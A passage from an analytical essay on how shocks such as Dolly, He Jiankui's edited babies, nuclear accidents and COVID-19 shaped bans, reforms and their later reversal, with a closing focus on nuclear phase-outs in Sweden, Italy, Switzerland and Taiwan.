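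The Council of Europe's protocol is a better candidate for a ban founded in response to Dolly. The Council had adopted the text of the Oviedo Convention in November 1996, three months before Dolly was announced, without an article on cloning people. It added the protocol, a separate treaty on the subject, just over a year later. Japan, which had no law against human cloning before Dolly, passed one in 2000 with prison terms of up to ten years. California's ban has a similar history. None of these places had an earlier ban to tighten, and it is hard to see what else would have led legislators to consider cloning at that time.

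### Why a demonstration was enough

Dolly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. She was a healthy lamb, so she counts as one only because of the harm that cloning might later cause. That harm was uncertain, since nobody knew whether the method would work in people. It also would not have been confined to a definable place or community, because those at risk were children not yet conceived. Dolly fits the suddenness part of the definition better. Her makers knew about her for seven months before the announcement, but most politicians heard the news when the public did.

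Dolly's birth removed one strong reason for legislators to ignore human cloning, the belief that nobody could do it. The feared use was also unusually easy to picture. People could imagine a copy of a dead child or a dictator without understanding cell nuclei, whereas few people can judge the engineering that determines a nuclear reactor's risk.

When Dolly was announced, institutions that could debate cloning and draft rules on it already existed. Clinton had recently appointed his bioethics commission, UNESCO's bioethics committee had been drafting its declaration since 1993, and the Council of Europe could add a protocol to a convention it had just finished. Similarly, nuclear phase-outs after Fukushima came fastest in countries that had a recent phase-out law to restore.

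The most important condition was probably that hardly anyone stood to lose from a ban. No clinic sold cloning, no patients relied on it, and the commission's narrow ban left farming and most laboratory work untouched. The contrast with research cloning supports this explanation. Reproductive and research cloning began with the same technique and became prominent because of Dolly, but reproductive cloning had almost no organised defenders, while research cloning had the support of scientists and patients. Governments readily condemned reproductive cloning, but attempts in Congress and at the United Nations to ban both together produced no binding law. Alarm about Dolly was the same in both debates, so the difference must lie in who stood to lose from a ban.

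A ban that requires people to give up little is also hard to test. The bans on human cloning may have prevented very little, because it remained dangerous and few people wanted it. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two macaques from fetal cells, which showed that nuclear transfer could work in primates, but no rush to clone people followed.

The low success rate of the technique that produced Dolly helped the case for bans in 1997, because safety was the one point on which a divided commission could agree. But a restraint based on safety becomes harder to defend as the technique improves. The commission recognized this and asked for a law with an expiry date. Restraint on heritable genome editing has since faced the same difficulty, as the safety argument has started to weaken.

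### He Jiankui and heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that a child and the child's descendants may carry the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He made the claim at an international summit on the subject, according to Foong (2025) in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. He Jiankui edited the embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Several studies have found large unintended changes in embryos treated this way, and possibly the loss of a whole chromosome, according to Hunt (2026) in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, written for CNN.

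This was also a capability demonstration, but it exposed children to unknown risks and broke an existing restraint. Germany's 1990 Act and the Oviedo Convention both forbade altering the human germline. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 29 of the countries that prohibit heritable editing have ratified the convention. The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* had replaced the 2001 cloning law with a wider rule. It allows clinics to implant only embryos that come from fertilisation and have unaltered DNA, with a possible exception to prevent serious mitochondrial disease.

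Scientific opinion on editing heritable human genes had begun to loosen before He Jiankui's announcement. KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) reported that the American science and medicine academies thought such editing might one day be permissible, but only for serious disease and under tight controls. New techniques had made the experiments seem reasonable to pursue later, so growing capability had weakened the taboo, the opposite of Dolly's effect.

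China had prohibited the procedure in health ministry rules since 2003, but those rules created no specific crime. In December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China's new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires work on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force from March 2021, made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. China's criminal ban on implanting cloned human embryos therefore came 24 years after Dolly, in response to a gene-editing scandal. For editing, He's experiment strengthened a restraint that China already had.

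Outside China the scandal produced proposals but no new treaty. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including some inventors of CRISPR, asked governments to declare that they would allow no clinical use of heritable genome editing for about five years, but they did not want a permanent ban (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). The five years passed without an international agreement. On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the call that November, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cites commercial efforts to make the practice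 seem normal.

These organisations work mainly on treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, so a moratorium would barely affect their work and might protect their field from another scandal. It would do much more harm to companies that want to edit embryos. Some families also have a stake, because screening embryos cannot help every couple with a serious inherited disease. Human cloning had few comparable supporters in 1997.

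In June 2026, new results challenged the safety argument. Two teams, led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia, reported using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos in the laboratory. Both found a lower risk of chromosome damage. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in either study, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier, but that the work had made it a possible treatment again. However, some embryos carried the edit in only part of their cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. Egli thinks clinical use is still a long way off.

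The new results led to further calls for restraint. Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued against any use for at least ten years because they see little medical need, no proof of safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Better editing could answer only the safety objection.

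No binding global moratorium exists as of late 2026, though Hunt reports that 70 countries ban the practice by law. Some national rules remain unsettled. In 2025, South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow heritable editing.

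## Why many disasters lead to safety rules or to nothing

After most disasters, governments either tighten the rules and let the activity continue or change very little. The nuclear phase-outs, the Antarctic mining ban and the cloning bans are exceptions, and studying only such cases would make disasters seem more likely to lead to bans than they are.

### How often disasters change policy

Political scientists have long expected disasters to bring reform, but most of their evidence comes from studies of one or a few disasters, usually famous ones. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues tested this expectation on 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021).

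Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy using governments' progress reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations plan for reducing damage from natural hazards. Governments scored their own progress on 22 activities, such as early-warning systems and emergency planning, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015.

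For the disasters, they used an international database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural events between 1970 and 2011. For each country, they divided the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses in 2007–2011 by the country's long-term average for each measure. This matters because a loss that is routine in one country can be a shock in another.

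About three-quarters of the countries reported better policies in the later period. But countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This held when Nohrstedt and colleagues averaged the usual level of disasters over ten, twenty, thirty or forty years, and when they controlled for national income, starting score and hazard type.

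Countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both had economic losses several times their thirty-year averages. Chile's score then rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The largest rise was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

The result may hide effects that cancel out. A disaster can draw attention to a weakness but also use up the money and staff the government needs to correct it. In a press release about the study, Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Daniel Nohrstedt adds that disputes over liability and guilt often hinder learning.

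The scores are also a rough measure, because officials graded their own governments and nobody outside verified the grades. All 85 countries had at least one disaster in 2007–2011, so the study can only compare countries with more and less exposure. The database includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and many such events would never have become focusing events in Birkland's sense.

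Natural hazards are an imperfect stand-in for technological accidents. Technological accidents may change policy more often than natural disasters do, because a government can close a reactor but cannot prevent an earthquake, and an accident usually has an owner or operator to blame. But the study measured better preparation, which threatens few people's livelihoods. If disasters do not reliably bring even that, there is little reason to expect them to bring restraint, which usually means that somebody loses a business or a job.

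The study would also have missed restraint that did occur. Nohrstedt mentions Japan, which scored zero for policy change although the Fukushima accident altered its energy policy. His results are good evidence against the idea that disasters generally make governments act, but they do not show how often accidents lead to bans.

### Reform at home after Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault at Three Mile Island, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, melted part of the fuel in one of the plant's two reactors. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

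President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and how equipment was designed for its users. In December 1979 the industry founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which set standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so that managers of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers. Companies had a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at any plant could damage them all.

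These reforms followed from the diagnosis that poorly trained operators and confusing equipment had caused the accident. Better training and equipment were the obvious answer, and the reactors could stay in use. The reforms raised the cost of nuclear power but did not forbid it.

Other governments mostly studied the accident. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary safety standards. In 1982 it began sending expert teams to inspect plants when host governments asked. No treaty followed, because no harmful radiation had crossed a border and the United States could correct its own failures. Sweden reacted more strongly and held its referendum on phasing out nuclear power, which shows how much a country's response to an accident depends on the debate already under way there.

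The Exxon Valdez spill ten years later also led to reform rather than restraint. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 ended the fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. It required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that they would be less likely to spill their oil if they struck a reef. It also increased what shipowners had to pay after a spill.

Congress had spent those years arguing about spills and who should pay for them, so the proposals it had ready when the public demanded action were on these subjects. The spill also had a plausible technical remedy, and buyers, workers and the state government depended on Alaska's oil.

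A government can pass a law after a disaster without having learned anything from it. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many such laws only put more money into existing programmes. The Oil Pollution Act did more by changing how companies built their ships.

### Treaties after Chernobyl and a plan after Fukushima

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, and no country could fix that alone. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a state to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states can ask for and provide emergency help.

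Governments negotiated the treaties that followed the Chernobyl accident very quickly. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, although far more complicated, had taken nine years. The IAEA already employed people who understood both reactors and treaty drafting. The Soviet Union was a member, so it did not have to accept an invitation from a Western government during the Cold War, and its new policy of openness made it easier to discuss the accident. In August 1986 Soviet officials gave the agency a detailed account of what had happened.

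The accident also led nuclear companies to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which copied the system of peer inspections that Americans had set up through INPO after an earlier accident.

None of this restricted nuclear power. A duty to report accidents assumes that reactors will keep running. The IAEA's purposes include spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so it was an unlikely place to propose giving it up. An existing institution can speed up the response to a disaster and steer it towards measures that suit the institution.

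The Fukushima accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded in 2011 with a non-binding action plan. One explanation is that most of the harm fell within Japan. Another is that the 1986 conventions on warnings and assistance had already filled the most obvious gap in the law. Both fit the facts, so they are hard to separate. The strongest measures after Fukushima were national phase-outs of nuclear power, which needed no foreign government's consent.

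### COVID-19, a stalled treaty and a research ban

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these accidents. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths during the pandemic range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The first laws that followed were mostly relief measures. DeLeo and colleagues reviewed the laws the United States Congress passed up to the autumn of 2020 and found money for businesses, testing and medical care, but nothing meant to prevent another pandemic. Some of the laws corrected earlier ones, for instance by loosening loan conditions for small firms after owners complained.

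Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), they got the votes by postponing the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from new pathogens and what they will receive in return. Governments cannot start to ratify the treaty until they have adopted the annex, for which Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* gives a target of May 2027. An eighth round of talks in September 2026 made little progress. In November, WHO said members still intended to meet the target (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

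The negotiators disagree about who gets vaccines. Lower-income countries remember that rich ones bought enough to vaccinate their populations several times over, and they want firm guarantees before they hand over data. Some propose a closed database whose users would have to sign contracts with WHO. Wealthy countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they oppose conditions on access to data because these would slow research. One compromise would attach the conditions to the sale of a product instead. Critics answer that a company that already has its vaccine can refuse. The United States, which has left WHO, is not taking part and is signing its own agreements with individual countries.

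The treaty is meant to prepare for pandemics and share the means of fighting them, so even a finished version would not count as restraint. The pandemic did contribute to one restraint, which arose from the dispute over how the virus began.

That dispute remains open. An expert group worked on the question for more than three years but did not receive much of the information it needed (WHO, 2025). WHO's director-general said that both a spillover from animals and a laboratory leak had to remain under consideration. American intelligence agencies are also divided.

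President Donald Trump nevertheless acted on the lab-leak theory. In May 2025 he ordered new limits on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens and can make them more infectious or more harmful. Scientists do this work to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. According to TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research*, officials at the signing presented the order as a response to the pandemic, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote that no laboratory was immune from leaks.

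The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed on 20 July, ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on the ground that there are some experiments nobody should do "in any circumstance". This counts as restraint because it is a decision to forgo an activity. The National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of its kind, although the government had paused funding for some of this work between 2014 and 2017.

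The ban, which was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, covers only research with federal support, while officials study what to do about private funding. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, so its scope depends largely on how the board interprets the word "dangerous". The ban resulted from politics as well as the pandemic. In 2020 Trump cancelled a grant that supported bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, and President Joe Biden's administration later partly restored it. The ban came only after Trump returned to office.

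### Conditions that help a crisis lead to cooperation

Comparing Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a crisis:

- People agree on what caused it.
- The harm crosses borders, so several countries have a stake in preventing a repeat.
- An institution with the necessary expertise and standing already exists.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.
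- The political interests of the main governments point the same way.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar list from different cases in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19 to see what might happen after a crisis involving AI.

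The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and knowledge to respond. Far-reaching banking reform followed, though poorer countries had little say in it. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 is a cautionary case, in which governments distrusted the experts, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

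From these cases, Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting change when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, the field has trusted experts, and coordinating institutions exist. This list omits a ready solution, though the paper elsewhere recommends negotiating frameworks in advance. It also has a stricter standard for shared harm than the first list. Radiation from Chernobyl crossed many borders but barely affected the United States, so the accident meets only the first list's standard.

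The table applies the five conditions to the cases in this section. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Event | Agreed cause | Harm across borders | Existing institution | Ready solution | Aligned politics | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | At home | National reform and an industry inspection body |
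| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Largely | No | Yes | Yes | At home, after the spill | Oil Pollution Act |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Little | Yes | Partly | Mixed | Non-binding international plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | No | Yes, very unequal | Yes, but weak | Partly | No | Treaty not in force |

The international results fit well, since Chernobyl meets every condition and led to binding treaties, while each of the other events misses at least one condition and led to none. But this support is weaker than it appears, because the conditions come partly from the same cases. Anyone who already knows that the pandemic treaty stalled can easily judge the politics to have been badly aligned. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* has a related problem. It gives one set of four factors before its case studies and two slightly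 different sets after them, which leaves a lot of freedom in explaining any particular outcome.

The conditions also fail in several cases. Harm across borders is evidently not necessary for a national legislature to act, since the Oil Pollution Act passed without it. The Exxon Valdez spill even influenced the Antarctic decision of governments it had not harmed, because people in Australia and France could imagine the same accident somewhere they cared about.

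Agreement about the cause seems to matter less than both lists imply. Chatham House argues that the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 helped prevent governments from seeing it as a shared threat, and that may be true of the first years. But the treaty is now stuck on vaccines and data, and knowing exactly how the virus began would not settle who should get them. A government that can act alone needs only to be convinced itself, and the American research ban went ahead while the cause was still in doubt.

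Finally, the conditions in these lists describe how easily governments can act together after a crisis, not whether they will choose strong safety measures or restraint. Chernobyl scores best in the table, but the conventions adopted after it did not shut down any reactors. Fukushima led two large European countries to give up nuclear power, even though it scores worse.

Chatham House also writes that crises frequently produce some kind of governance, which seems to contradict Nohrstedt's results. The findings probably differ because Chatham House looked at a few enormous crises that people still discuss, while Nohrstedt and colleagues counted thousands of events that most people outside the affected countries never heard of.

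### What turns a response towards restraint

A disaster usually leads to a ban only if people believe that nobody can fix the fault. After Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez spill, reformers assumed that the faults could be fixed. After Chernobyl, governments with other types of reactor could blame the bad Soviet design and the plant's operators.

The argument over gain-of-function research depends on the same point. If every laboratory will leak sooner or later, as Kennedy's remark implies, better laboratories cannot make the most dangerous experiments acceptable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology disagrees in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He thinks the United States should invest in facilities and training to do the research safely, because a ban would hamper efforts to detect, prevent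 and treat disease. Both sides accept that an accident could be terrible, but they differ on how far good practice can reduce the chance of one and on how much the research contributes to medicine.

Restraint is easier when a replacement exists. The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had warned since 1974 about these chemicals, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but for ten years their makers lobbied successfully against regulation. The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica made the issue urgent. By then DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit, and it came to support controls. Congress had no comparable substitute for Alaskan oil in 1989.

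Restraint is also more likely when the technology has weak defenders. American nuclear companies were rich and well organised, and by founding INPO they could show that they were dealing with the problem themselves. Oil companies had even more influence. Gain-of-function researchers are in a weaker position because many depend on funding from the government that wants to stop them, and an administration can withdraw its own funding without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The prohibition also accommodates its most powerful potential opponents, since officials say it does not stop the development of essential medical products.

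These influences affect one another. A wealthy industry can pay for the research that makes a technology safer and for the campaign that persuades the public it is safe. It can also invent the replacement, as DuPont did, and profit from the ban. Safety rules weaken the case for restraint, because once a government has passed a reform, anyone who still wants a ban has to argue, before the reform has had time to work, that it will fail.

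Restraint also does not require all three. Germany returned to its phase-out after Fukushima even though its reactor owners had been powerful enough to win an extension only months earlier.

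## How long a disaster keeps a restraint in place

Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, twelve years after Fukushima, but several other countries that turned against nuclear power have since changed course. Italy passed a law in September 2026 that prepares for new reactors. Sweden, which promised in 1980 to give up nuclear power, has decided to buy most of a company that plans to build three. Meanwhile, the Antarctic mining ban remains in force, and some countries have widened their bans on human cloning. Something besides the memory of a shock must help keep restraints in place, since a reactor explosion should be more memorable than the birth of a healthy cloned lamb.

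### How a past shock can hold a restraint

A ban passed in the alarm after a disaster stays in force by default, and even a majority in parliament may not be enough to lift it. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures can force a national vote on a new law. When parliament voted in 2026 to lift the ban on new reactors, opponents submitted more than 131,800 signatures, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), and so delayed the repeal without a new accident.

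A past disaster also gives defenders of a ban a simple argument. Defenders of a nuclear power ban can just cite Chernobyl, while anyone who wants to lift it has to discuss electricity demand and reactor design. Hinderstein, the Carnegie Endowment's vice president for studies, argues in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (2026) that public approval of nuclear power has never recovered in many places, and that people came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy.

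By 2026, however, opponents of new reactors often objected to their cost. Social Democrats in the Swiss parliament insisted on settling the costs first, according to news.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*. Sweden's Greens argued that new reactors were too expensive and too slow to build, the Greek financial site newmoney reported in *Σουηδία*. Fear of an accident may still influence the voters these parties want to reach, but they evidently no longer rely on it alone.

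Fear of blame also gives cautious politicians a reason to leave a ban alone. A minister who lifts it would be an obvious target after another accident. Keeping it may contribute to high electricity prices, but the minister can blame those on world markets, at least while voters don't connect the ban with their bills.

In Taiwan, opposition politicians have started to blame the restraint itself. The Kuomintang demanded that President William Lai apologise for the nuclear phase-out as regulators prepared to approve restarting the last reactor the island had shut down, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026).

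### Sweden from the 1980 referendum to new reactors

Sweden held its nuclear power referendum on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Voters chose among three proposals, all of which involved an eventual phase-out. Two, with 18.9 and 39.1 per cent of the vote, would have let Sweden finish and use twelve reactors. The third, with 38.7 per cent, would have stopped further expansion and closed the working reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date.

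This was a promise to give up nuclear power later. Six reactors were operating at the time of the vote, and twelve by 1985. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline but decided to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. They shut in 1999 and 2005.

Public opinion, which researchers at the University of Gothenburg have tracked since 1986, followed a different course. Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026), in *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* ("Make Sweden nuclear-great again"), report that a few months after Chernobyl, 75 per cent of Swedes favoured a long-term phase-out of nuclear power and only 12 per cent wanted to keep using it. Support for continued use grew in the following years as the effect of the disaster slowly wore off.

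Swedish support for a nuclear phase-out fell from 57 to 34 per cent between 1998 and 2003, a large part of its total fall since 1986. What people knew about Chernobyl had not changed, but the phase-out had begun and Sweden was closing a working power station, Barsebäck. Even among supporters of the governing Social Democrats, no majority favoured the closure. As in Downs's account of the issue-attention cycle, support fell once the costs were plain.

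Parliament voted narrowly in 2010 to allow replacement reactors, at a time when more Swedes favoured using nuclear power than abandoning it. Then the Fukushima accident happened. The table combines figures from Holmberg and colleagues with those in Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman's *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (2025).

| Autumn survey | Phase out in the long term | Keep using in the long term |
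|---|---|---|
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 75% | 12% |
| 2010 | 39% | 44% |
| 2011, after Fukushima | 44% | 35% |
| 2017 | 58% | 26% |
| 2020 | 49% | 31% |
| 2021 | 43% | 40% |
| 2022 | 31% | 54% |
| 2025 | 30% | 49% |

Fukushima clearly moved Swedish opinion, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise in support for a nuclear phase-out. Support grew by five points in the first survey after the accident and by another fourteen over the next six years. If the accident had been the main cause, support should have risen mostly at the start and then faded.

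Party politics fits the later changes better. Holmberg and colleagues note that support for a phase-out peaked around the time of a broad cross-party energy agreement in 2016, and started to fall after the Christian Democrats and then the Moderates left the agreement. Among Moderate supporters, the share who wanted to keep using nuclear power rose from 35 per cent in 2017 to 80 per cent in 2022. By 2025, 80 per cent of people clearly on the right wanted to keep nuclear power, compared with 23 per cent of those clearly on the left. Nationalist views also predicted support for nuclear power, even after the researchers controlled for left-right position and interest in the environment.

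Six Swedish reactors closed between 1999 and 2020. Either a phase-out law or low electricity prices can lead to a closure. newmoney attributes all six to political pressure, but that explanation fits the two Barsebäck reactors better than the other four, whose owners said they were unprofitable.

Sweden has since moved from allowing new reactors to paying for them. In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 per cent stake in Videberg Kraft, which plans to build three small reactors near the Ringhals plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). The initial investment is at most 1.8 billion kronor, but an official inquiry expected the wider programme to need about 300 billion kronor in state loans, according to Realtid's *Regeringen föll*.

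The opposition won the election of 13 September 2026 by 176 seats to the government's 173, which could have stopped these plans, but the Social Democrats did not want to stop the project. They asked for similar support for other large fossil-free power sources and a broad energy agreement before any investment decision. The Greens still opposed new reactors, according to Realtid.

The opposition parties failed to form a government, and the Centre Party changed sides. Its agreement with the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals promised that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue", according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). Parliament approved Ulf Kristersson for another term as prime minister on 30 November. His coalition holds only 136 of 349 seats, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda*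 (2026), so its spending still depends on other parties.

### Generations, safer reactors and rival shocks

A simple explanation for the change is that people who remember an accident die, and younger people don't share their fear. Polling in Italy fits this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026), a June 2026 survey found that about 55 per cent of Italians supported next-generation nuclear plants, with the strongest support among younger people with no direct memory of Chernobyl.

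Sweden shows the opposite pattern. In 2025, 41 per cent of Swedes aged 16 to 29 wanted to keep using nuclear power, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 50 per cent of those over 64. Everyone in the oldest group was an adult when Chernobyl exploded. Support among people over 64 had been 24 per cent in 2017. That rise is too large to come mainly from older opponents dying, so many people who remembered the accident must have changed their minds.

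The wording of the question also affects how much opposition a poll finds. Analysgruppen (2026), a network of experts from the energy industry and universities, commissioned a Swedish poll in which 5 per cent wanted politicians to phase out nuclear power. Another 29 per cent wanted to use the existing reactors but build no more. The Gothenburg survey would probably count many of that group as supporters of a phase-out, because one of its phase-out options is to use the reactors until they wear out. In 2024, 25 per cent of Swedes chose that option and 6 per cent wanted a phase-out as soon as possible. Many more Swedes therefore oppose new reactors than want to close working ones.

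A safer version of a technology weakens a restraint because it is harder to compare with the version that caused the disaster. Hinderstein points out that few reactors of the Chernobyl type remain, all in Russia and with safety improvements, and that newer designs have cooling and shutdown features that rely on physical laws instead of human action. Italy's government promotes small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories. Its energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, said that nuclear power "isn't a return to the past". The new designs also help the government get around two referendums, because it can claim that voters rejected a different technology.

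The safety claims are still largely untested, since hardly anyone has operated the new designs commercially. The promise of a safer technology can weaken a restraint before the technology has a track record. No comparable promise has emerged in the cloning debate.

A rival shock draws attention to a danger that the restraint makes worse. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to a gas crisis in Europe and made dependence on imported fuel look dangerous. Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy cites the invasion, rising electricity demand and climate targets as reasons to return to nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power already had proposals, so they could use the crisis much as anti-nuclear campaigners had used Fukushima.

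But the gas crisis mostly accelerated changes already under way. In Sweden, support for using nuclear power rose by 23 points between autumn 2020 and autumn 2022, and nine of those points came before the invasion. European electricity prices were already rising in late 2021, so energy costs may explain part of the earlier increase too.

Taiwan had a similar sequence. In May 2025 its legislature passed a law that made reactor restarts possible. War in the Middle East raised fuel prices in 2026. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that by the end of August, the natural gas costs of Taipower, the state electricity company, were more than NT$70 billion (about US$2.15 billion) above prewar levels. Business groups then asked for a faster restart, so the price shock strengthened a reversal that was already in law.

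### Where nuclear restraints stood in late 2026

Italy has taken the main legal step towards repeal but has no new reactors to build yet. The lower house had passed the government's bill by early June (World Nuclear News, *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*, 2026), and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions. The government has twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. Italy also lacks a permanent store for the waste from its old reactors, and finding a town willing to accept one may be harder than passing the law.

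Switzerland's ban on building nuclear power plants remains in force at least until a referendum on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again—But No One Wants To*, declared the ban "history" after a narrow vote in the lower house in June, but this was premature because repeal still needs voters' approval. The government, the Swiss People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives support repeal. The Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party oppose it.

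Taiwan completed its nuclear phase-out and started to reverse it in May 2025. The governing Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed when its forty-year licence expired, and the legislature changed the law so that operators could apply to renew licences for old reactors.

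Most voters in an August 2025 referendum backed restarting Maanshan, but the measure failed because turnout was too low (Berliner Zeitung, *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*). Taipower submitted a restart plan in March 2026, and the regulator had completed its review by 28 September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). Taipower must still carry out safety checks and obtain an operating licence, so the reactor can't restart before 2028.

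In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out act, including the ban on new reactors, by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Japan had no ban to repeal, and its companies began restarting reactors in 2015 under new safety rules. In early 2026 Tepco, which owns the wrecked Fukushima station, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

Denmark and Germany have kept their restraints longer. The Danish parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985, before Chernobyl. The subject became so settled that election researchers there stopped asking about it after 1981 and resumed only in 2022. In 2025 the government began to study newer reactor types without lifting the exclusion. Germany still had its ban in early 2026, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz had criticised the phase-out. Operators were dismantling the old plants, so repealing the ban would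 no longer be enough to bring them back.

| Country | Latest major step | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Repeal, May 2025 | Repealed |
| Italy | Final Senate vote, September 2026 | Framework for a return adopted, no reactor authorised |
| Sweden | Coalition agreement, November 2026 | Repealed, with state support for new reactors |
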